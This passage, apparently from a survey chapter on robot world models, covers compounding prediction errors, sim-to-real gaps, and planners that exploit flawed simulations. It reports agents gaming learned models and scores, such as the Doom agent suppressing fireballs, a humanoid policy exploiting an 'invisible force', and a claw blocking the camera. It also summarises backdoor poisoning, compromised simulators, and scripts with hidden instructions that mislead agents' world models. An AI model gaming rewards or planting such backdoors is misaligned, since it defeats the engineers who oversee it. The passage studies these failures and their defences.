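Real errors are not independent, so long rollouts can be more or less accurate than calculated. If all the errors fell in the same 5% of episodes, perhaps those with a shiny or transparent object, the model would predict the other 95% correctly from start to finish. But if one wrongly predicted grasp also makes the next three predictions wrong, accuracy falls as the episode goes on. A later action can also correct an earlier error, for example by closing a drawer that should already have been closed.

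Image quality can also decline more gradually. Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) used *Nano World Models*, a small open-source system for studying world models, to generate 46 frames of a shooting game from four real ones. The scene layout and camera movement held up, but weapons and surface textures slowly lost detail. Using more computation on each frame reduced the error but did not stop it from growing.

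How long a simulation must stay accurate depends on how far ahead the system looks. A robot that replans after every action starts each rollout from a new camera image, so a few accurate seconds may be enough. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 86.1 on the G2 over the first ten seconds. Scores for whole episodes matter more when a policy trains in the simulation for minutes at a time.

### Why models imagine success

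People who record robot demonstrations usually keep the successful ones, so in the data a gripper that closes near an apple almost always lifts it. A model can therefore predict most of its training videos from the starting scene, without learning exactly where the gripper has to close.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, express this as a product of two influences:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

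The first term represents what usually happens in such a scene, and the second represents what the particular action adds. Suppose the scene alone gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of a successful lift, but the gripper's position makes a miss more likely and divides those odds by 10. The combined odds are still 5 to 1 in favour of a lift, so the model would show the apple rising in about 83% of its videos.

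This explanation is a hypothesis, but the benchmark's results fit it. Yang and colleagues tested 12 versions of world models with actions that should fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. The 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo, a robot world model trained largely on videos of people, preserved the failure in 48.7% of cases. After further training on successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot, its score for completing ordinary tasks rose from 14% to 92%, but it preserved only 23.1% of the failures. The larger 14-billion-parameter version did worse, preserving 12.8% both before and after this training.

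A high score for preserving failures can also be misleading. Wan 2.1, a general video generator, scored highest, at 87.2%, but in a pilot study the team found its videos so implausible that they rarely showed a recognisable success.

*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately five pretrained models predicted the movement of objects in a simulator, including objects that the gripper had pushed, tilted or dropped. It compared their predictions with a baseline that repeated the first frame, as if nothing moved. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline.

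One remedy is to add failures to the training data, though this does not work for every model. Zhao and colleagues shifted, rotated or mistimed successful grasps in a physics engine and recorded the results, producing a dataset of about 62,000 attempts. Training on a selection of these, with extra weight on the areas of contact, lowered Cosmos 3 Nano's error for object movement by 28.2%. Even then, it was only 31% more accurate than the still image. The same training raised DreamDojo's error for objects by about a fifth but improved its predictions of the gripper.

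The kind of failure in the training data matters too. If the data show only one action for each starting scene, a model can learn that some scenes end in failure without learning which actions cause it. To address this, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful demonstrations and changed the actions from a chosen moment onwards, at several levels of severity. They carried out every altered version to see whether it failed, then trained the model on both the failures and the attempts that still succeeded.

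Before this training, Cosmos Policy gave a high predicted value to 80% of 484 failed attempts in the LIBERO simulator. Afterwards the figure averaged 38% over four training runs. With the number of failures held constant, altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the predicted values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for failures recorded from an ordinary policy. On a physical arm, another model trained only on successes made predictions that resembled success in 27 of 30 failed attempts. Two versions trained with the altered demonstrations made this mistake in 10 and 12 of the 30.

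Some of the improvement came from the model predicting failure more often, even for attempts that succeeded. In the main LIBERO test, the share of successful attempts that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. On a set of longer tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5% of the failed attempts, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of the successful ones. A test for falsely predicted success therefore has to include successful actions as well as failed ones.

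### Models that ignore the action

A model's predictions can depend so little on the action that planning with the model is impossible. Huang and colleagues showed this with PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They trained the same kind of predictor in three latent spaces. One came from an image compressor, and the other two came from Web-DINO and V-JEPA 2.1, networks that encode the content of images and video.

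They then gave each predictor an action sequence known to reach the goal, a sequence of zeros and a random sequence, and measured how far each predicted result was from the goal. With the image compressor, the distances were 0.014, 0.075 and 0.081, so the correct actions brought the prediction much closer to the goal. With Web-DINO, the distances were 0.83404, 0.83404 and 0.83407. The V-JEPA 2.1 results were almost as uniform.

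A planner that used the image compressor succeeded in 25% of attempts, while the other two planners never succeeded. A larger search didn't help, because every candidate led to practically the same prediction. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to a training method that did not force the predictor to use the actions. The latent spaces probably did not cause it, since V-JEPA 2-AC plans successfully with similar features. The warning about ignored actions in Pan's thesis comes from this experiment.

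A model that only partly ignores the robot's actions is harder to detect than one that ignores them completely. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,750 action sequences from 50 simulated tasks. The sequences included expert demonstrations, expert actions replayed from a different starting position, slightly altered expert actions, actions generated by a policy, and a wider sample of the robot's possible movements.

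All six models, trained on expert demonstrations, followed unfamiliar actions less accurately than familiar ones. The error in the gripper's path, which combined position and rotation, grew by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 centimetres. An extra two centimetres is enough to turn a grasp into a miss, so a planner could compare grasps that the robot would never make. The share of videos with visible defects, such as a broken or vanishing arm, rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the path error of one model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, by a third.

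### Training a model on the effects of actions

*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes AFFECT, a training method published in November that penalises a model for reacting to changes in an action differently from the real world. It works as follows:

1. A policy trained on unstructured human play moves objects around. A program adds random noise to its commands and records exactly what it added.
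2. The program measures how features of the real videos vary with the noise. For example, harder pushes tend to move a cube further.
3. The world model generates videos for the same starting images and commands, and the program measures how their features vary with the noise.
4. Training reduces the difference between the two relationships, alongside the usual error in the predicted video.

The added penalty is

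L = Σᵢⱼ (E[gᵢ · (φⱼ(O) − φⱼ(Ô))] / sᵢⱼ)²

Here gᵢ is a feature of the noise minus its expected value, φⱼ is a feature of the video, O is the real video and Ô is the generated one. The number sᵢⱼ puts the features on the same scale, and E is an average over many recordings. Suppose a model moves a cube left whenever the real cube moves right. Over many videos, the real and generated cubes could have the same mix of positions, so comparing their average positions would miss the error. Multiplying by gᵢ reveals it because the real and generated cubes respond to the noise in opposite directions.

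This requires less than comparing alternative actions from the same starting point, because the robot never has to restore a scene exactly and nobody has to label the attempts as successes or failures.

In the planning tests, five versions of a policy proposed actions, a world model predicted a video of each result, and a separate network scored the videos. On five pick-and-place tasks in a simulator, choosing a proposal at random succeeded in 46.7% of attempts. Using DreamDojo as the world model raised this to 60.0%, and using DreamDojo trained with AFFECT raised it to 68.3%. On a real two-armed ALOHA-2 robot, which had to open a bin and throw away two objects, AFFECT improved average success by 8.4 percentage points over ordinary DreamDojo.

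The proposals and the scoring network were the same in both conditions, so the gain very likely comes from better predictions. The gain is also encouraging because choosing between candidates achieved almost nothing in the Oxford team's experiments with Cosmos Policy. Proposals from five versions of a policy probably differ more in their results than repeated samples from one version, so accurate predictions are more useful for choosing between them. AFFECT also brought policies' success rates inside the world model closer to their real ones, which matters for testing before deployment.

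### Turning predictions into motion or decisions

Researchers can also test a prediction by having a robot act on it. In WoW-World-Eval, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, a model generates a video of a task from an image and a written instruction. An inverse dynamics model converts the video into motor commands, and a real robot carries them out. On nine tasks, most video models had success rates close to zero, while a model called WoW succeeded in 40.74% of attempts.

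The near-zero scores show that a convincing video can be useless to a robot, but the cause is unclear. The inverse dynamics model learned only from real recordings, so a small oddity in a generated image might lead to a bad command even if the movement in the video was right. The comparison also favours WoW, since some researchers developed both WoW and the benchmark, and the nine tasks came from their laboratory's data.

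RoboWM-Bench also extracts actions from generated videos, but it replays them in a simulated reconstruction of a real scene. This makes the test safer and easier to repeat, though an error in the reconstruction can make a good prediction fail. WorldArena measures how well world models produce training data, evaluate policies and plan actions, mainly in the RoboTwin simulator. Duan and colleagues point out that neither benchmark checks predictions directly against what a real robot did with the same actions.

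*WorldModelGym*, from the AI company Reka, measures how much an agent's performance drops when it acts on a world model's predictions. A fixed policy first plays normally and earns an average return R₁. It then plays again in the real environment, but receives the world model's predicted images instead of real ones, and earns R₂. The score is R₂/R₁, so a policy that earns 80 points normally and 60 with predicted images keeps 75% of its performance. In environments with random events, the model receives real observations at set intervals because it cannot predict which events will occur.

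Errors that make no difference to the policy, such as a wrongly coloured wall, do not affect this score. Because the policy is fixed before the test, it cannot learn to avoid situations where the model is wrong, or to exploit the model's errors as a planner might. But the test covers only the actions this policy chooses, so a model could score well and still be wrong about the alternatives a planner would need to compare. The "actual" environments in WorldModelGym's 125 tasks are themselves simulations, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot manipulation tasks, so a high score does not show that a model matches the physical world.

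### The sim-to-real gap of physics engines

A physics engine has no habit of imagining success. If the gripper closes beside the apple, the contact solver finds no force on the apple and leaves it on the table. Its errors come from wrong measurements and from simplified equations, and most fall under four headings:

- **Friction.** An engine typically uses one coefficient for each pair of surfaces. Real friction changes with dust, moisture, wear and speed. Friction and material properties are also hard to determine from images alone, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, note.
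- **Contact.** Real fingertips flatten against an object and spread the force over an area, while many simulations use a few contact points between rigid shapes. A tiny difference in where an edge first touches can decide whether a box slides or tips over.
- **Delay.** Motors take time to respond to a command. If a gripper moves at half a metre per second, an unmodelled delay of 40 milliseconds puts it two centimetres from where the simulation expects it, far enough to miss the apple.
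- **Sensors.** Real cameras blur fast movement, and depth cameras often fail on glass or shiny metal. A policy that learned from perfect simulated measurements may react badly to these faults.

*Domain randomisation* deals with the uncertainty by varying the simulation. Each practice run uses new values for friction, mass, delay, lighting and sensor noise, so the policy has to learn behaviour that works across all of them. OpenAI used this method in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block to a series of target positions. On the physical hand, the policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with zero for a policy trained without randomisation. Randomisation increased the simulated practice needed from three years to about 100.

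A planner can simulate several values for friction, as it did for the jug's unknown water level, though this multiplies the computation. The range of values has to include the real one, and engineers may not know how wide to make it. If it is too wide, the robot becomes needlessly cautious or finds no action that works for every value. Varying the values also cannot add an effect that the equations leave out. If the engine doesn't model how wet cardboard softens, the box will stay stiff in every simulation.

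*System identification* narrows the range by measurement. Engineers compare real and simulated runs, as World Labs does with its scenes, and adjust the simulation's parameters θ to reduce the total difference between the states:

θ* = argmin Σₜ ‖sₜ(real) − sₜ(θ)‖²

Different simulation parameters can fit the same measurements. Suppose a box on a table starts to slide when a robot pushes it with 2 newtons. The box could weigh half a kilogram and have a friction coefficient of 0.4, or weigh a kilogram and have a coefficient of 0.2. Both versions correctly predict when the box starts to slide, but lifting the lighter box takes about 5 newtons and lifting the heavier one takes about 10. Lifting the box once would show which version is right, so the choice of test movements matters as much as the fitting. Even a good fit becomes outdated as gripper pads wear and joints loosen.

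*Learned corrections* keep the physics engine and train a network to predict its remaining error:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + δ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here f is the engine and δ the correction. Engineers can also replace only the part of the simulation that is hardest to write by hand with a learned model. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to predict the force the motors would produce. They added the network to a physics engine and used it to train walking policies, which worked on the physical robot.

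Learned corrections can capture friction and delays that nobody knows how to describe with equations, but they are reliable only in conditions similar to the recordings used for training. A correction learned on dry concrete may be wrong on wet tiles, and a network trained only on recordings of firm grasps has no examples of an apple slipping. A correction that changes positions directly can also push an object into a table after the contact solver has kept them apart.

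Engineers often combine the methods by measuring what they can, learning a correction for the motors and randomising whatever remains uncertain. The combination may still fail if the robot meets a condition that nobody thought to vary or record.

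## What happens when a planner relies on a wrong simulation?

A planner simulates many plans and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Some plans look good only because the model is wrong about them. Choosing the best prediction favours these plans as well as the good ones, so a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about the plans that a robot actually carries out. *RENEW* (2026) uses the term *model exploitation* for policies that find situations the model predicts wrongly and earn high simulated scores there that do not carry over to the real environment. Searching for high scores is enough to cause this, even without any intent to exploit the model.

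### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose every plan has a true value of 0, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The errors average zero, so the estimate for a plan picked in advance is unbiased. But a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate also picks the largest error, so it overestimates that plan's value by an average of about 1.03s with 4 plans, 1.77s with 16, and 2.51s with 100. V-JEPA 2-AC compared 800 candidates per round, which would give about 3.2s.

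Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where the option with the best forecast tends to disappoint. It doesn't depend on the plans being equally good, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows. Let V be a plan's estimate and μ its true worth. The chosen plan has at least as high an estimate as the truly best plan, and at most the same true worth. Therefore

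V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The right-hand side is the error on one fixed plan, which averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more.

Searching is still worthwhile if the plans really differ. Suppose their true worths also vary around 0 with a standard deviation of s. The best-looking of 16 plans then looks worth 2.5s and is really worth 1.25s on average. The planner overrates it by a factor of two, but it is still much better than a random plan. Errors that affect all plans equally, such as adding two seconds to every lift of a jug, don't change the ranking. Similar plans also share much of their error, so the planner overrates the best-looking of 800 similar plans by less than it would if their errors were independent.

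A planner can go seriously wrong because its model is usually much less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose a robot compares 10 familiar plans, each truly worth 1, with 10 unfamiliar plans, each truly worth 0. Its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar plans and 3 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest estimate is about 1.8 among the familiar plans and about 4.6 among the unfamiliar ones. If the robot picks the plan with the highest estimate, it will choose an unfamiliar one about 96% of the time. If it chose at random, it would do so only half the time, so searching makes the robot's actions worse in this case.

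*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general result. It calls a model exploitable if the model reverses the true order of some pair of policies. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously and some are better than others, a model must rank all of them in their true order, rate them all the same, or reverse at least one pair. This holds even when only nearly optimal policies are considered. The theorem therefore shows that almost any learned model is exploitable, but it does not show that the exploitation will matter, because the outcomes of the reversed pair might differ by only a drop of spilled water. It also covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most realistic models of robots.

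### From a learned game to a humanoid robot

The best-known case is from 2018 and involves small networks, so it is useful as history but not as evidence about current models. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned version of Doom, monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found two tricks that don't work in the actual game. It moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts, and if a fireball began to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball disappear.

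Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent received the model's internal memory as well as a description of the current image. It could therefore learn which movements pushed that memory into a state where no fireballs appeared. They reduced the cheating by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes the model's next state more random. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each controller in the actual game:

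| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random scores about 210 in the actual game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated score was high mainly because the model had stopped producing fireballs, whatever the agent did. At 1.15, the learned game was harder than the actual one, and the controller scored higher in the actual game. A trick that depends on precise movements probably works less often when the results of those movements vary. Too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from, and only tests in the actual game could show which temperature was best.

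Physics engines have loopholes too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes agents that played hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo engine. The agents could move without touching the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps through the walls and out of the seekers' reach.

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) describes a robot case that closely resembles the Doom one. The team trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. Training took place entirely inside a video world model built from recordings of the real robot. The policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, which made the simulated box jump into its grasp. It also learned to keep the hand at a distance and draw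 the box towards it with what the team calls an "invisible force". After the team repaired the model, a new policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

Policies trained in an imperfect model can still work in the real world. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that policies trained in its video world model often worked well on a real robot. But it warns that small errors in depth or contact can turn a simulated failure into a success, and that a policy can gradually learn to rely on these errors, so that it succeeds more in simulation but less in reality. *HaWMPO* (2026) also warns that imagined successes can act as false rewards when a vision-language-action policy trains in a world model.

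These failures are hard to find by checking predictions on recorded actions, because the recordings may contain nothing like the exploit. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* therefore describes exploitation as the strictest test of a simulator. Testers let a policy or planner search the model for high scores, then check whether it has found a visual glitch, a false contact or a loophole in the scoring.

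### Errors in the score

A planner can also go wrong when its predictions are right but its scoring is wrong. For example, the model may correctly predict that a gripper will knock a cup over, while the score counts any contact with the cup as progress. A model that shows a box jumping into a robot's hand instead has an error in its dynamics (the part that predicts change).

*AI Finds A Way* describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched short clips of a robot claw, all from a single camera, and judged which came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A planner that scores predicted images could make the same mistake, because a claw in front of a cup can look much like a claw around it.

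Amigo and colleagues had a problem with the score in another task, where a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. The score gave 1 point for each image that resembled a demonstration and 10 for each image with the cube in the goal. With short episodes, a policy trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting single points. Reaching the goal would have earned more, but the policy had learned to collect the easier reward. Longer episodes avoided the problem, and the team's own training method succeeded with both lengths.

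Engineers can often tell wrong dynamics from a wrong score by carrying out the plan. If the real result differs from the predicted one, the dynamics are wrong. If the two results match and the score is high but the task is not done, the score is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a wrong score in a perfect simulation could reproduce any reversal that wrong dynamics cause, so a planner's bad choice alone is not enough to identify the error. The two errors need different repairs. More recordings of moving cubes will not fix a score that rewards standing near a cube, and penalizing uncertain predictions won't help if the predictions are certain and correct.

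### Penalties for uncertainty

One remedy for errors in the dynamics is to subtract a penalty from the score of any plan whose outcome is uncertain. The planner chooses the plan with the highest value of

J − λu

where J is the predicted score, u is an estimate of how uncertain that score is, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts.

In the example with 20 plans, suppose u equals the true standard deviation of the errors, 0.5 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones. With λ = 1, the best familiar plan's score falls from about 1.8 to 1.3 and the best unfamiliar plan's from 4.6 to 1.6, so the planner will still often choose badly. With λ = 2, the scores fall to 0.8 and −1.4, and the planner will choose a familiar plan about 89% of the time. If λ is too large, the robot rejects every new action, including those it needs. In practice u is only an estimate, and the penalty fails if u is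 small where the model's errors are large.

A common way to estimate u is to train several models separately (an *ensemble*) and measure how much they disagree. *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) uses an ensemble of three to choose among five actions proposed by a fixed policy. Each model predicts the effect of an action in a latent space and scores it. The action's overall score is the average of the three scores minus their standard deviation, which is the formula above with λ = 1.

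Suppose the models give one action scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the action's final score, the average minus the standard deviation, is 0.24. Another action, with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, has a lower average of 0.47 but a standard deviation of only 0.05. Its final score is 0.42, so the robot chooses it.

The team tested the method on 1,800 attempts at simulated tasks from CLIPort, a pick-and-place benchmark. The policy's own first choice succeeded in 33.9% of attempts. Choosing by the average score raised this to 35.7%, and subtracting the disagreement as a penalty raised it to 36.7%. In some attempts the ensemble's choice failed where the policy's first choice would have succeeded, and the penalty reduced these from 71 to 37. It also reduced the attempts in which the ensemble's choice succeeded where the policy's would have failed,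 but by less, from 103 to 87.

The full system, which adds a small network that compares the predicted effects of the actions, raised success from 76.3% to 78.6% on MetaWorld, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks. Results varied widely between tasks. Success at pushing an object with a stick rose from 50% to 90%, while success at turning a dial fell from 48% to 18%. KeyStone, a method that chooses between proposals by their geometric consistency and predicts no outcomes, reached 78.2%, so predicting the consequences did little better on this benchmark than a much simpler check. All the tests took place in simulation.

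### When every model shares the error

Disagreement reveals an error only if the models make different errors. Write the estimate from model m as

Vₘ = μ + c + eₘ

where μ is the plan's true worth, c is an error that all the models share and eₘ is the error of that model alone. Averaging many models makes the individual errors cancel, but c stays the same. The spread between the estimates also depends only on the individual errors, so c adds nothing to the penalty.

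Suppose c has a standard deviation of 0.8s and each eₘ has one of 0.6s, for a combined standard deviation of s. Even with an unlimited number of models, the ensemble would overestimate the best-looking of 100 equally good plans by 2.51 × 0.8s, or about 2s. That is only a fifth less than the overestimate from a single model.

In robotics, the models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they often learn from the same recordings. If those recordings show only successful grasps, all three models may wrongly predict that an off-centre grip will lift an apple. When their predictions match exactly, the penalty for disagreement is zero. The three predictors in EmbodiedSkills share training data and the network that encodes their camera images, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce correlated errors and harmful choices.

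Combining different kinds of models should help, since a physics engine and a video model have different weaknesses. But both may start from the same camera image, and if that image doesn't show that the floor is wet, both may wrongly predict that a robot can stop in time.

### Familiar actions and short plans

A planner can also stay close to actions that the model has seen. One way is to choose the action a that maximises

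J(a) + β log π₀(a | s)

Here π₀(a | s) is the probability that a trained policy would choose that action in state s, and β sets the strength of the preference. Actions that the policy is less likely to choose receive a larger penalty. *PlayWorld* recommends a similar penalty when training a policy in a world model, to keep the policy close to how it was before that training began. EmbodiedSkills is stricter and considers only actions that the policy proposed.

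This remedy fails when the right action is unusual. A robot that has always carried jugs slowly may need to jerk one away from a falling shelf. It also fails when a common action is wrong for an unfamiliar scene. Reaching straight across a table may be the most common movement in the training data, but it is a bad idea if a lit candle is in the way. The planner also cannot choose a good action that the policy never proposes.

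Planning only a few steps ahead limits how far errors can grow. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far is safe in environments with a finite number of states. Let the reward for each step be between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. Let ε be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate, meaning that the model and reality may not disagree about which of two policies is better by more than ε in both cases. The longest safe horizon is

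H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

H is an *effective* horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If the model's error δ is 1% and ε is 1, H is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.25% raises H to 21 steps, so planning safely for twice as many steps requires a model about four times as accurate.

The formula is less useful for a robot whose model predicts exact positions, because it treats an error of a millimetre the same as an error of a metre. If the model places a cup a millimetre from its real position at every step, it assigns zero probability to the correct state, so δ is 1. The formula then guarantees only two steps, even though the error may be harmless.

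Replanning after each action corrects the planner's estimate of the state but doesn't fix the model. If the G1 humanoid had planned with its original model, it might have held out its hand and waited for the box to slide over. The next camera image would have shown that the box hadn't moved, but the model could have predicted again that it was about to. Replanning also doesn't help if the first action does irreversible harm, such as knocking over a full jug. A short plan may also miss harm that appears only later, unless a learned estimate of the final state's value accounts for it, and that estimate can be wrong too.

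### Retraining on the plans that failed

The most direct repair is to show the model what really happens when a robot carries out the plans it overrated. Amigo and colleagues did this with the G1:

1. They trained a policy inside the world model until it found an exploit.
2. They ran that policy on the real robot and recorded the results.
3. They added the recordings to all the earlier data and trained the model further.
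4. They trained a policy in the updated model and looked for new exploits.

Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. In the team's before-and-after examples, the box no longer jumped into the hand or slid towards it. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that copied demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance. The real-robot tests also didn't include a policy trained in the unrepaired model, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the repairs.

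This method collects data where it is most useful, because the search finds the errors that raise the score. However, the robot has to carry out plans that engineers expect to fail, which is acceptable with a box on a table but not with a car on a public road. Each repair can also leave or create other errors, so even after seven rounds, an eighth could find more. *PlayWorld* recommends using real trials to decide when to stop a policy's training early, which should catch the point where further gains inside the model no longer help the robot. Early stopping limits the damage but does not repair the model, and it can miss rare failures if there are few trials.

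### Deliberate corruption

An attacker can deliberately introduce errors where they do the most harm. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers on attacks and defences for robots and other physical AI systems. Three kinds of attack matter especially for planners that use a simulation.

**Altered inputs** can make every rollout start from the same wrong state. Small changes to what a camera sees can make a vehicle misread a stop sign, and false signals can cause errors in other sensors' readings. An ensemble may not reveal the error, because all its models receive the same altered image. Comparing independent sensors, such as a camera and a force sensor in a robot's wrist, makes tampering easier to detect, but Li and colleagues also list weaknesses in how systems combine sensor data.

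**Poisoned training data** can plant a *backdoor* in a world model, an error that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so the model may predict well in all of them. Retraining on failures won't remove the backdoor unless the robot happens to encounter the trigger. Large world models are hard to protect because they learn from many datasets and from internet video that nobody has fully checked.

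**A compromised simulator** can corrupt a policy during training. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rathbun and colleagues in which an attacker changes how the simulator responds to actions but leaves the rewards alone. The resulting policy contains a hidden behaviour that inspecting the rewards would not reveal. Developers can verify where the software came from and compare simulated runs with real ones, though the comparison covers only the conditions they try.

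### What attacks on software agents suggest about machines

Imgrund and colleagues studied agents that run commands on a computer. Before running a script, such an agent can use a text-based world model to predict the result. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may approve a harmful script. In one of their examples, a clean-up script deletes the contents of a folder whose location is stored in a setting. The world model predicts the result as if the setting exists, but it is missing on the real computer, so the script deletes system files instead.

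The team used a freely available language model to generate 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven possible weaknesses. It ran each script in an isolated test environment with limits on time and memory, and compared the result with predictions from two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. Each figure below is the share of scripts for which the model predicted the output exactly:

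| Weakness tested | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the script to mislead the model | 96% | 55% |
| Code that looks like a familiar program but behaves differently | 91% | 31% |
| Long or endless computations | 48% | 31% |
| Details of software versions | 41% | 9% |
| Random or unpredictable order of events | 31% | 9% |
| Very long outputs | 25% | 16% |
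| Facts about the computer or network | 5% | 11% |
| All scripts | 48% | 23% |

Qwen-AgentWorld resisted hidden instructions well, although they are a serious weakness of ordinary language models. It did worst when the answer depended on something outside the script. The models also tended to predict success, as video world models do with grasps. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, which indicates whether a program succeeded, for 97% of scripts that finished normally and 49% of scripts that ran out of time or memory. The Code World Model was correct for only 1% of the scripts that ran out of time or memory.

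These figures measure wrong predictions, not successful attacks. They count any output that isn't an exact match as wrong, even though an error such as the wrong time of day is usually harmless. Both models also received instructions written for Qwen-AgentWorld, which may have put the other model at a disadvantage. The team published no complete attack on a working agent and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a model. The results are convincing evidence that a predicted output is not enough to establish that a script is safe, but they don't measure how often an attacker could cause real damage.

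Imgrund and colleagues recommend defences at three levels, which they do not test:

- **The world model** should receive more information about the actual computer, and its training should include misleading scripts.
- **The agent** should remove comments and unused code before asking for a prediction. It should look up facts such as the date or generate random numbers in advance, then use the same values in the real run. Several predictions of the same script can reveal outcomes that depend on chance.
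- **The real system** should limit how much time and memory any script can use, whatever the world model predicts.

The percentages do not carry over to robots. A robot doesn't need to predict a jug's position exactly, and its rollouts normally have a fixed length, so endless computations are less of a problem. An attacker also has less control over a physical scene, where light, distance and camera angles change, than over a script, where they choose every character. But a software agent can often try a script on an isolated copy of the computer and restore a backup if it goes wrong, whereas a robot has no exact copy of a kitchen to test in and cannot undo an injury such as a burnt hand.

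The underlying weakness also affects robots, because a world model cannot account for facts missing from its input. A robot may lack information about a box's weight, just as a software agent may lack information about whether a setting exists. The robot can lift the box slightly to check its weight, much as the agent can look up the setting, but it cannot fix a floor's friction in advance the way software can fix a random number. The recommendation to treat the world model as an untrusted component applies to both. A robot's equivalent of a time and memory limit is a cap on speed and force that holds even when the model predicts a faster movement would be safe.

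## Can simulation stop a dangerous action before it happens?

A cap on speed or force limits the damage a robot can do and requires no prediction. A more selective check predicts the outcome of each proposed action and blocks only the harmful ones. In 2014, three roboticists built a small robot that used such a check to protect others as well as itself.

### A robot that simulated its effect on others

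Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, placed a wheeled robot, A, in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres across. A second robot, H, stood in for a person. H could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. Every half-second, A's program went through this loop:

1. A tracking system measured the position and direction of both robots.
2. A simulator on a laptop tried about 30 places that A could move to and predicted 10 seconds of movement by both robots for each. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so 300 seconds of simulation fitted into each half-second.
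3. The program rated the danger to A and to H in each predicted future.
4. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise, it chose the action that was least dangerous for H.

The paper illustrates the last step with a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If A stands still, it scores 0 but the person falls into the hole and scores 10. If A moves into the person's path, they collide at low speed and both score 4. The rule therefore selects the collision. Winfield explains on Robohub that this "consequence engine" runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and blocks bad actions.

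When A was alone, it always avoided the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away. This worked in every run.

In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one robot in about 58% and both in 9%, so it saved neither in about 14 runs. In the failed run that the paper describes, the simulation showed both robots in equal danger, and A tried to save both until it was too late for either. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls another such run "really great dithering". The successful rescues depended on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the simulation sometimes detected danger to one of them first.

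The program kept no memory between cycles. Each cycle began from fresh measurements, so its predictions became more accurate as A approached H, but A could also abandon a rescue it had begun. The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two robots because it considered this an ethical decision, not an engineering one. But picking one at random and sticking with it would probably have saved more robots without valuing either above the other.

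These trials tested the decision loop more than the simulation. Engineers had programmed the hole's position into the simulator, cameras around the arena tracked every robot, and A predicted H's path by extending it in a straight line.

### The same simulation with a different goal

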